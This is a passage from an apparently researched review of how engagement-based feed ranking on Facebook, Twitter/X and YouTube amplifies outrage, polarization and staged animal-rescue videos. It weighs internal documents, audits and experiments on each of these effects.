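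The best evidence Lerman cites for such loops is MusicLab, an experiment that asked people to evaluate songs by unknown artists. When the site ranked songs by earlier downloads, a few songs took most of the attention, and different songs succeeded in otherwise identical runs. A song's quality, as measured by a group that saw no rankings, did little to predict its popularity. Lerman also connects the same mechanisms to political polarization and teenagers' mental health, but only as a proposal for research. She acknowledges that the causal effect of social media on mental health remains in dispute.

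### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 change is the best-documented case of a company choosing a new metric for a humane purpose. *More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing* (Blank and Xu, 2016), written by two Facebook employees, explained that the company asked thousands of people every day to rate their experience. Facebook had already learned that likes, clicks, comments and shares did not always show what people found most meaningful. For example, someone might want to see an article about a serious event without wanting to like it.

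In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook was changing its product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that such interaction was better for well-being than passively watching videos, and he said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed, explained that the software would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher in the feed.

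*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, found that Facebook also had a less public motive, a fear among staff that users might eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people were posting less about their own lives. The company drew up the new metric quickly that December, according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. An employee in a training video saw no conflict between the two motives, saying that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them anyway.

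The new metric, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave points for different kinds of behaviour.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

A holiday photograph with 40 likes earned 40 points, while a post that drew two long comments earned 60, even if both comments were furious. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The metric seems to have counted some plainly hostile exchanges. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists an internal note on a plan to stop bullying, engagement bait and excessive comments from adding to the metric.

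The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while comments fell more slowly than before and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to one memo, users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

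Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that autumn. One of BuzzFeed's most successful posts was a list titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Articles on animals and self-care had trouble reaching readers. He said his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of the year, so Peretti had a commercial reason to object. But Facebook's data scientists took up his complaint in a memo about unhealthy effects on politics and news. In other internal memos, employees blamed the heavy weight given to reshares, among which misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common.

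Political parties told Facebook much the same. In April 2019, two of its researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80 per cent negative, explicitly because of the change to the algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed they tried to avoid these, but "ultimately 'you use what works.'" The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Parties have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own attacks, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, but the complaints came from several countries and match what Facebook's own staff found about reshares.

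### The angry face

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017 Facebook's ranking treated every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes, on the theory that posts with many reactions kept people more engaged. According to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*, Zuckerberg had encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they didn't like. Users who did so could push more such posts into other people's feeds, and perhaps into their own.

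A Facebook employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague answered, "It's possible." According to an extract in Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*, Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. A proposal that year to reduce the value of reactions failed at the last moment, and a staffer wrote that the company had opted for caution by "not trying to distinguish different reaction types".

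In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of an emoji reaction to one and a half likes, and it later cut the weight of the angry face to zero. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before. If so, giving weight to angry reactions had worsened what users saw without making them more active.

Other repairs risked lowering the metric itself, and Facebook came to judge them by that effect. Part of the 2018 formula, which staff called "downstream MSI", ranked a post higher if the software predicted that people would comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that weakening this part for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it. She wrote that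 Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

An internal Facebook document proposed going further and removing downstream MSI from all posts in countries at risk of violence, because the software that labelled posts as political missed many of them there. In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Reducing political content also has drawbacks. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) notes concerns that people who see less news may be easier to mislead, since exposure to news increases knowledge and reduces misperceptions.

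### The company's defence

Facebook's internal researchers said that a ranking change rewarded outrage and pushed publishers and political parties towards it. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said that the change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but it does not rebut the researchers' narrower claim. Another spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that Facebook had tested various versions of the ranking before launch and done significant research. Such tests could miss the problem, because publishers and parties had little reason to change their posts until the new ranking applied to nearly everyone.

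Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering at Facebook, argued that people will find some way to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to track down abuses. His argument is close to Goodhart's law. It is a fair defence of the engineers who chose the weights in 2018, since no formula would have been safe from exploitation. It defends the company's conduct in 2019 and 2020 less well, because by then the company had evidence of harm and delayed or limited some of the fixes its staff proposed.

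A stronger defence is that ranking itself is useful. In a presentation from May 2018 titled "Is Ranking Good?", a Facebook employee answered "Probably" and said that people used Facebook less as soon as the company switched ranking off. Under the chips model, however, use is not proof of benefit. The employee also saw a drawback in how ranking hides dull posts. It gives people little reason not to add friends they barely know, so friending comes to mean only that the person might one day share something interesting. Cameron and colleagues report that other employees disagreed in the comments.

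### Did the change make users more extreme?

The leaked documents describe posts and the people who make them, but contain much less information about whether users' own politics changed. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) addresses that question with an economic model and survey data from Italy and the United States.

In the model, people look for news about some fact, such as the benefit of a vaccine. Each person starts with an imperfect impression of the truth, in most cases fairly close to it, and each news item reports it imperfectly. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a like or share adds a further amount that the platform chooses. More popular items move up the list, where more people click on them. People with more extreme views are more likely to like and share, an assumption based on earlier studies of political sharing.

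If the platform gives no weight to likes and shares, most clicks go to items near the truth. As the weight rises, the people who share most gain more influence over the ranking, and items from the extremes move up for everyone. Engagement increases, but so do polarization and the average distance between what people read and the truth. The paper calls this "crowding out the truth". It can happen even if no one prefers falsehood, because the moderate majority has less influence on the ranking.

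The effect of giving shares more weight in a ranking formula depends on who shares. If moderates and extremists are equally likely to share, as may be the case with film recommendations or reviews of a service, more weight on sharing raises engagement and reduces misinformation and polarization. This happens because most people's views are close to the truth, so most shares go to items close to it. The same formula can therefore reduce misinformation and polarization on a topic like recipes and increase them on a topic like elections.

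To test the prediction, Germano and colleagues treated Facebook's 2018 change as an increase in the weight on sharing. Using 26,558 Italian survey responses from June 2017 to June 2018, they compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not, before and after the change. Before it, about 36 per cent of respondents placed themselves outside the political centre. After it, the internet group became 4.6 to 5.8 percentage points more likely to do so, relative to the other group. The two groups had followed parallel trends until the change, and the gap became statistically significant in the third month after it. In the United States, Facebook users also became more extreme and more hostile to the other side, relative to non-users.

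The Italian survey did not ask about Facebook, so the study relied on the fact that it was by far the country's largest social network. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, during the study period. The regional controls account for campaign effects that were the same for everyone in a region, but not for a stronger effect on internet users than on people who got their politics from television. The measure of extremism is also broad, because it counts anyone who answered "left" or "right" instead of "centre-left" or "centre-right".

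However, in experiments on Facebook before the 2020 American election, neither of two changes to users' feeds significantly altered their political attitudes. For three months, researchers gave some users a chronological feed and removed reshares from others' feeds. Both changes affected what people saw and how much they used the platform. Germano and colleagues suggest that three months may be too short, and that altering a few people's feeds doesn't change how everyone else behaves. Such an experiment would not have affected how harshly a Polish party decided to attack its rivals. That could explain why the two sets of results differ, but they could also differ because the Italian election, not Facebook, caused the effect found in the survey comparison.

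## Does engagement ranking favour posts that people do not endorse?

Someone may reply to every post about a celebrity feud and still say they are sick of hearing about it. Engagement-based ranking depends mostly on revealed preferences, which a platform infers from people's behaviour, rather than stated preferences, which are what people say they want. Economists have tended to trust behaviour over answers, because people don't always do what they say and may give the answer they think the questioner wants. Researchers need both kinds of evidence to find out whether a feed favours posts that its users don't endorse. Since 2023, several teams have gathered both without the platforms' help, using browser extensions that copy people's feeds.

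Researchers also need something to compare each feed with, since a feed full of angry posts may only show that its owner follows angry people. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of YouTube. Later studies found that viewers often reached extreme political channels through subscriptions and links on other sites, although many people had suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading them there. The usual comparison is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. If the ranked feed is angrier than the chronological one, the user's choice of accounts can't fully explain the anger.

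### Twitter users rate their own feeds

In February 2023, Milli and her colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users through a website for paid online tasks. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking chose for each person, hiding the page while it worked so that nobody saw the tweets early. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked participants about every tweet, including how its author seemed to feel, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

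Of the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose, 62 per cent expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feeds, according to an earlier version of the paper. Hostility towards the author's political opponents appeared in 46 per cent, compared with 38 per cent. After reading the tweets the algorithm chose, people felt worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side. They also felt angrier, sadder, more anxious and happier, so the ranking favoured emotional tweets of several kinds, though anger rose the most. Readers judged the tweets themselves and might see hostility whenever an opponent speaks, but the language model GPT-4 gave similar results when it labelled the same tweets.

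Overall, readers preferred the algorithm's choices to the chronological ones by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its choices of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. Both differences are small. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one, even though readers rated the ranked feed's political tweets lower.

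The next part of the study gives some reason to think that people really did dislike angry political tweets, and were not just giving the researchers the respectable answer.

### A feed built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues gave each tweet a score of 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader didn't want more. They then built a new feed for each person from the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. Tweets in the new feeds expressed more happiness and less anger than those in Twitter's feeds, and were less partisan. But nearly all the reduction in partisan and hostile tweets came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side were about as common as before.

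Many respondents were content to read attacks on their opponents, although they didn't want to read attacks on themselves. People trying to look fair-minded are unlikely to have given those answers. A feed that shows users what they endorse can therefore still be unfair to the people they dislike.

Ranking by stated preference might also create an echo chamber, where people mostly see views they already hold. In contrast, Twitter's ranking raised the share of political tweets written by the reader's opponents from 11 per cent in chronological feeds to 16 per cent, while the share from the reader's own side rose only from 48 to 50 per cent. Agan and colleagues found that Facebook's engagement-based ranking favoured people of the user's own race or religion, and that ranking by stated preference reduced this. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own race or religion mostly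 by reflex, but their own party partly on purpose.

The risk of shutting out the other side may be smaller on a real platform. The study used only about twenty tweets per person, and Twitter had picked half of them for engagement, so polite tweets from opponents may have been scarce. Breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one made the feed much less hostile without shutting out opponents.

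The study's participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats. The study also captured each feed at particular moments, and rating twenty tweets one by one differs from scrolling past them. Still, other research has found a similar gap between choosing something and being glad of it afterwards. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, people were more likely to choose recommendations that matched what they actually wanted than ones that matched what they ideally wanted. They also enjoyed the recommendations based on their actual preferences more, but felt their time was less well spent.

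### Posts that clash with users' values

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people what they care about in life, rather than whether they endorse single posts. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, shortly before the US presidential election. Each person completed a survey on 19 values, such as caring, tradition and concern for nature, taken from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model trained on human judgements scored posts for the same values.

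The researchers looked only at posts from accounts each person followed, and worked out which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed. They could then compare each person's ranking of the 19 values with the order in which the feed promoted them. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 that they have no relation.

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans | All users |
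|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | – | – | 0.302 |
| Values the feed promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 | −0.150 |
| Values users thought the feed promoted | 0.031 | 0.162 | – |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 | – |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 | – |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 | – |

People followed accounts whose posts broadly matched their values, but the feed tended to promote the posts from those accounts that matched less well. Users didn't fully notice this, and on average thought the feed slightly favoured their values. The overall correlation of −0.150 is weak, and it compares lists of values, so it doesn't measure how many posts a user would reject. The correlation was close to zero for Republicans, and became slightly positive, at 0.037, when Epstein and colleagues repeated the study. It was negative for Democrats both times. The evidence for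 a mismatch is therefore much stronger for Democrats than for X's users as a whole.

The feed promoted posts expressing tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society, and demoted posts expressing care and dependability. It also demoted posts expressing self-enhancement, the group of values that includes power and achievement, so it did not simply reward selfishness. Someone who values tradition might consider these changes an improvement.

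### Replies, and X's answer

The study found a mismatch between people's values and the posts they replied to, but people mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university AI institute's account of the study, overstates these results in reporting that people engage more readily with posts they object to than with agreeable ones. Epstein and colleagues propose that Democrats on X often reply to posts that clash with their values, so the software learns to predict more replies to such posts and shows Democrats more of them, which leads to more replies. In the code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could carry 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

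The theory is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin. It comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people over 24 hours, and only 6.8 per cent of people's actions were replies. If that share holds for the 961, the researchers had about 65 replies to study. They say the mechanism still needs an experimental test. Epstein also told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that X might have more right-wing content, in which case Democrats could see more posts they object to whether or not they reply.

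X didn't answer 404 Media's request for comment, but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed on the platform that the algorithm had once favoured replies and said, "This is no longer true." He also wrote that predicting replies had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger), and that the company had known angry replies led to people seeing more of it. His account supports the researchers' theory better than their own 24 hours of data do, because X can see far more replies than they could.

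Bier said that in July 2026 X had given predicted replies a "15x boost" on friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that figure. In the code X released in August, the bonus for mutual follows makes the reply weight four times as large, not fifteen. The change may still work, because it moves friends' posts above provocative posts from strangers, but it does little about friends who provoke people. The feeds that Epstein and colleagues studied were almost two years old by then, so their correlations may not describe X after the change.

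### Moral language and sharing

In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analysed Twitter debates on contentious topics and found that each moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets. They called this pattern moral contagion. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* explains that such words appear in both a dictionary of moral terms and a dictionary of emotional ones. Hendrix (2021) gives "fight" and "war" as examples in *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*.

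Other researchers questioned the evidence for moral contagion. Milli and colleagues describe the replications as mixed, citing, among others, Burton, Cruz and Hahn's 2021 paper *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*. They also point out that studies of this kind didn't account for whom people followed. People who write in moral language may have followers who share more of everything, in which case the studies would wrongly attribute the extra sharing to the language.

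In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) repeated the original analysis on a much larger sample, with a preregistered plan, and found that each moral-emotional word went with 15 per cent more sharing. They also combined all the data they could find (27 studies by five laboratories, according to the preprint) and got 12 or 13 per cent, depending on the version of the paper. If the effect multiplies from word to word, three such words would go with about 40 per cent more sharing. Brady and Van Bavel had also worked on the original study, but the data came from several groups, and the result held when a language model identified the moral-emotional content.

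The link between moral-emotional language and sharing looks real, though smaller than the first estimate. But pooling more studies can't show that the words cause the sharing if the studies all have the same weakness. Sharing also doesn't show that people dislike what they spread. In the study of values on X, reposts matched people's own values better than likes or replies did. A ranking that rewards sharing may well promote moral outrage that the sharers endorse but the recipients would rather not see.

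### A loop that needs no disagreement

Feeds can also drift towards extreme posts when everybody clicks on what they agree with. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2025) models this effect and tests the model on people. Germano and Gómez worked on both this paper and the "crowding out the truth" model.

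In the new model, a list holds ten articles about the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum. The chance that someone clicks on an article depends on its place in the list and how well its politics suit them. As in the older model, popular articles move up the list, with a click adding 1 point to an article's score and a like or share adding an extra η. A second setting, λ, controls personalization. At λ = 0 everyone sees the same list, while at λ = 1 the left, centre and right each have their own list, which only that group's behaviour can change.

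The researchers first measured how people behave when the lists don't respond to them. They showed 432 Americans randomly ordered lists of articles on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Each place higher in the list made an article about 9 per cent more likely to be clicked, so the top article was roughly twice as likely to be clicked as the bottom one if people liked them equally. People preferred articles from their own part of the political spectrum. About half of those on the far left and far right said they would like or share what they had read, compared with 30 to 40 per cent of people nearer the middle.

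That last difference gives extreme users more influence over the ranking. Suppose a click adds 1 point to an article's score and a like or share adds another 100. Someone who likes or shares half of what they read then adds 51 points per click on average, while someone who does so 35 per cent of the time adds 36. With many users, this steadily moves extreme articles up the ranking, where other people on the same side are more likely to click on them.

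In the main experiment, 1,534 people used lists of articles whose order changed as they and earlier visitors clicked. Some saw a shared list that counted only clicks. Others saw a list for their own political group, on which a like or share was worth 100 extra points. On the shared list, centrist articles ranked highest, at an average of 2.4 out of ten. On the right's list they fell to 5.5, while far-right articles rose from 7.7 to 3.2. On the left's list, far-left articles rose from 6.0 to 4.1. With the group lists, people on both sides clicked about 20 per cent more often on extreme articles from their own side and less often on centrist ones. People in the centre hardly changed what they clicked on.

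The increase in extreme clicks was not statistically significant for climate change, and the gap between left and right did not grow for gender policies. The experiment also switched on personalization and the reward for likes and shares together, so it can't separate their effects. Computer simulations of the same model suggest that personalization did more to divide left from right than the reward did. Every headline carried a political label, which probably made it easier to choose a side. Participants also only said what they would share, and did not share anything.

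This loop differs from the one that Epstein and colleagues suspect on X. If people reply to posts that offend them, a ranking that rewards replies should bring them more posts by opponents. If they instead share what they agree with, a personalized ranking should bring them more extreme posts from their own side. Twitter's ranking in 2023 raised the share of posts from both sides, but more so for opponents. Guess and colleagues found that Facebook's ranking also raised both, but more so for the user's own side. Both loops could operate, and their relative strength could depend on the platform and on which actions its formula rewards. Asking users what they endorse would help to detect a drift towards opponents' posts, but could miss a drift towards more extreme posts from their own side, because they may approve of each step.

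### From what people see to what they think

Changing what people see doesn't necessarily change their opinions. The strongest evidence for this is an experiment that Guess and colleagues ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. A chronological feed had no detectable effect on Facebook users' political attitudes or on polarization. D'Ignazi and colleagues note that critics have since disputed how far the experiment reflects normal conditions.

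Milli and colleagues used a narrower measure than Guess did, asking people how they felt about their opponents immediately after reading each tweet. Irritation measured then may fade within hours, so both results can be right.

An experiment on X suggests another explanation, that switching off a ranking may not undo its earlier effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Their main results cover 4,965 people. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed, X's default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effect of switching the ranking on as well as off.

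People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked feed became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasised, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. People who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change. Neither move affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

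The accounts people followed may explain the difference. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many from news organisations. People who switched to the ranked feed began following conservative activists. People who switched away kept following the same accounts, so activists they had discovered through the ranking would still appear in their chronological feeds. If the same thing had happened on Facebook before 2020, turning off the ranking for three months might have changed little.

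The effect may instead reflect the kind of people who had chosen the chronological feed. They were older, better educated and more interested in news, and had deliberately avoided the default. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, but people who dislike being steered may react differently to a ranked feed. The effect also seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unchanged, though the sample was too small to be sure.

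A move to the right also doesn't show that X was promoting posts people didn't endorse, since users who followed the activists presumably wanted to hear more from them. But the experiment makes stated preferences harder to use as a standard. If seven weeks of a ranked feed can change someone's views on Ukraine, it may also change which posts about Ukraine they say they want. In a survey taken afterwards, the feed might appear to suit them well partly because it helped form the views they report.

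### How neutral is a chronological feed?

The same problem affects the chronological feeds that researchers use as a baseline. After the experiment on X, people who had moved to the ranked feed would have found 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not. Comparing the two kinds of feed for those who had moved would have underestimated the ranking's influence, because some of it would have been in both. Milli's audit and Epstein's study may also have underestimated it, since both took the accounts a person followed as given. Epstein's study also left out posts from accounts the person did not follow, which make up much of what "For You" can add.

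A chronological feed also has a bias, because it favours accounts that post often. News organisations supplied 27 per cent of the posts in the chronological feeds on X and 11 per cent of those in the ranked feeds, so someone comparing the two might conclude either that ranking hides news or that the chronological feed shows too much of it. The choice of baseline can also reverse the answer. In 2023, Twitter's ranking gave people slightly more of what they said they wanted than a chronological feed did, but less than a feed built from their stated preferences. It also showed them more posts by their opponents than the chronological feed did, and more hostility than the feed built from their preferences.

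Some problems may also persist without engagement-based ranking. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a small platform whose 500 users were language models, each playing a person based on an American election survey. The users could post, repost and follow one another. They split into partisan groups, and the most popular tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers. Users who were more partisan attracted slightly more followers, but the correlation averaged only 0.11 across five runs and was close to zero in one of them.

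Larooij and Törnberg rightly present this as evidence that the problems arise without a complex recommendation algorithm, but the platform still rewarded engagement, since half of each user's timeline consisted of strangers' posts chosen for being widely reposted. A better test is the version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order. Attention became far more equal, and the most-followed user had 56 followers on average, down from 203. But the partisan groups remained, and the link between extreme views and popularity grew stronger. The researchers suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when popular posts are not pushed to the top.

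The simulated users were language models playing Republicans and Democrats, and they may exaggerate how partisans behave. The simulation can show that such a result is possible but not how common it is. Larooij and Törnberg suspect the cause is that reposting and following reinforce each other. Users repost posts that stir their emotions, other users discover and follow the people who wrote them, and those people then have a larger audience for their next posts.

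## How do the rewards change what people make?

Ranking can influence new posts as well as sort existing ones, because people can see how many views, likes and shares each of their posts gets. Those who want a bigger audience can make more of whatever did well. Some political parties told Facebook they had done this after it changed its ranking in 2018. Ranking can also affect creators who never check these numbers. People whose videos reach nobody tend to give up, and newcomers copy the videos they see, which are mostly the successful ones.

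### Staged animal rescues

In one popular kind of video, a passer-by saves an animal at the last moment, such as a puppy caught in a python's coils or a dog tied to a railway track. Some of these rescues are real, but in others the filmmakers have put the animal in danger to film themselves saving it.

Asia for Animals' *Spot the Scam* (2024) summarises a report on staged rescues by the Social Media Animal Cruelty Coalition, a group of 29 animal protection organisations. In several of the videos, a mother cat lies wide-eyed and unable to move while her kittens cry and try to feed, before a rescuer nurses her back to health. Vets who watched them suspect that someone drugged the cats. Another video shows a puppy with its head stuck in a bottle that someone seems to have cut to fit. Other creators stick beans or seeds to a dog's fur and pick them off with tweezers as if they were ticks.

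The supposed predators suffer too. World Animal Protection's *Views that abuse* (2021) describes snakes with bleeding snouts and birds of prey with clipped wings, all injured before the "attack" began. The charity thinks creators probably repeat each scene several times to get the best footage.

Creators earn money from fake animal rescue videos through advertising and donations. Khatsenkova reports in *Fake animal rescue videos are a money-making scam, say campaigners* that a popular video can make thousands of euros. About a fifth of the content in the coalition's report also asked viewers for donations, usually through PayPal links. Lady Freethinker's *How fake rescue content is harming animals and deceiving the public* describes a Virginia man who allegedly tortured cats and posted hundreds of videos of them to get money from viewers. One cat that was supposedly dying of cancer had a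 fractured skull and spine.

Lady Freethinker, an American animal charity, has also estimated that YouTube videos of animal abuse earn around $15 million for their creators and up to $12 million for YouTube, according to Keeling (2021) in *Social media platforms under fire*. These figures cover every kind of abuse, so the income from staged rescues alone would be lower.

### Why pity raises the score

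Viewers who pity an animal do most of the things that engagement-based ranking rewards. They keep watching until the animal is safe, thank the rescuer in the comments and share the video. The longer the danger lasts, the longer they watch, so the creator has a reason to delay the rescue. In one video from the coalition's report, someone tries unsuccessfully for 12 minutes to pull what looks like a small snake out of a monkey's ear.

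Under X's weights from August 2026, for example, if delaying the rescue added a minute of expected viewing, it would raise a post's score by 0.24, almost as much as a 50% chance of a like. The animal's distress keeps people watching. If viewers cared less about animals, fewer would stay to see the rescue, and there would be less reason to stage one.

Viewers who recognise that a rescue video is fake can still help it spread. Born Free's *New report explores fake animal rescues on social media* warns that even a dislike or a comment condemning the video makes it more visible. WSAVA, an international association of small-animal vets, also advises against reacting, even negatively. This is good advice about comments but too broad for all negative reactions, since X's formula counts predicted reports against a post.

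### How many people see them, and what they think

The coalition collected 1,022 links to staged rescues in six weeks. According to Lady Freethinker, 605 of these links had a total of 572 million views, an average of about 945,000 each, though news reports often attribute that total to all 1,022. Animals Asia's *Spot the Scam* reports that TikTok hosted about a quarter of the links but accounted for more than 278 million of the views, almost half.

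These figures show that staged rescues can reach a very large audience, but not how common they are. The campaigners were looking for such videos, so each platform's share of the links depends partly on where they searched. They also had to judge which rescues were fake without knowing how the videos were made. The sign they found in every case was that no genuine animal organisation seemed to be involved, but that would also be true of a real rescue by a neighbour. The same animal appearing in several videos is stronger evidence of staging. The platforms suggested about 22 per cent of the links to the researchers without a search. But recommendations depend on what a user has watched, so people who had spent weeks watching staged rescues would probably be shown more of them than other users.

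In *The viewer doesn't always seem to care*, Harrington and colleagues (2023) studied 241 YouTube videos that showed clear cruelty to animals and strong evidence of staging. One had over 100 million views. The researchers found little sign that viewers disliked the videos, and viewers varied in whether they noticed the staging or worried about the animals.

Most of that evidence concerns one genre, because Harrington and colleagues searched YouTube for "primitive man saves" and "primitive boy saves", then added similar videos from a campaign group's database. According to their data notes, they analysed the wording of comments on only five videos. The results would not include people who were disgusted and left without clicking anything. World Animal Protection counted more than three times as many likes as dislikes on 50 popular rescue videos, but that count would also miss these viewers.

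Other evidence suggests that many people overlook suffering in animal videos. The Star's *Fake animal rescue videos are scams* (2025) reports on a German survey of more than 3,200 people about "funny" videos, such as clips of animals in costumes. Nearly all had seen such videos, but only 46 per cent recognised that the animals were suffering.

Asking viewers what they want to see would do little to stop staged rescue videos, because someone who believes a man has saved a puppy may sincerely want more videos like it. A feed built from stated preferences, like the one Milli and colleagues tested, could promote these videos just as an engagement-based feed does.

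### Has YouTube's ban worked?

YouTube announced on 25 March 2021 that it would ban staged rescues. Over the next ten weeks, World Animal Protection found 47 new staged rescue videos using just two search terms. The videos had more than 7 million views in total, over 6 million of them from a single video. By September, YouTube had widened its written rule on animal abuse to cover staged rescues that put animals in harmful scenarios.

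Enforcement was slow. In August 2021 the coalition reported 60 videos of various kinds of animal abuse, 41 of them to YouTube and the rest to TikTok and Facebook. Keeling writes that 58 were still online in mid-August. After the coalition published its findings, YouTube said it had removed 17 videos and closed two channels. Two years later, according to Khatsenkova, Lady Freethinker had tracked more than a hundred staged rescues posted since the ban.

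The ban remains in YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies*. A first offence usually brings a warning with no penalty to the channel, and YouTube can close a channel after three strikes within 90 days or one case of severe abuse. A creator can therefore make a staged rescue, collect the views and lose only the video. Enforcement also depends heavily on viewers reporting videos, and Harrington and colleagues doubt that a platform should rely on them when so many don't notice the cruelty or don't mind it.

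Lady Freethinker's *Animal Cruelty Goes Viral* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026 its four researchers logged 188 links to staged rescues: 73 on Facebook, 56 on YouTube, 53 on TikTok and 6 on Instagram. They found none on X. The 2024 count of 1,022 links came from a coalition, and the four researchers didn't have time to log everything they found, so the drop doesn't mean that staged rescues have become rarer.

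Removals may have improved. Of the 1,657 links the charity logged for all kinds of cruelty, 1,123 no longer worked by 18 September. But the charity had made an agreement with Meta early in the year and sent it nearly a thousand links directly, so it didn't know how many videos would have disappeared without that help. The coalition still considers Meta's efforts inadequate, and SMACC's *Petition to End Online Animal Cruelty on Meta* argues that the company has the technology and money to do more.

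### Learning to be outraged

People who stage rescues presumably do so deliberately, but other users may change what they post without noticing, because they repeat whatever gets a good response. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), tested this on Twitter. The researchers trained software to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Some had tweeted about the Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court nomination, and others about a United Airlines passenger whom security officers had dragged off a plane.

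In one study, people whose outraged tweets got more likes and shares than usual tended to express more outrage afterwards. The effect was small. Someone who received twice their normal feedback would express about 2 or 3 per cent more outrage the next day. The increase could add up over months of posting, but the study did not show that outrage keeps growing at that rate.

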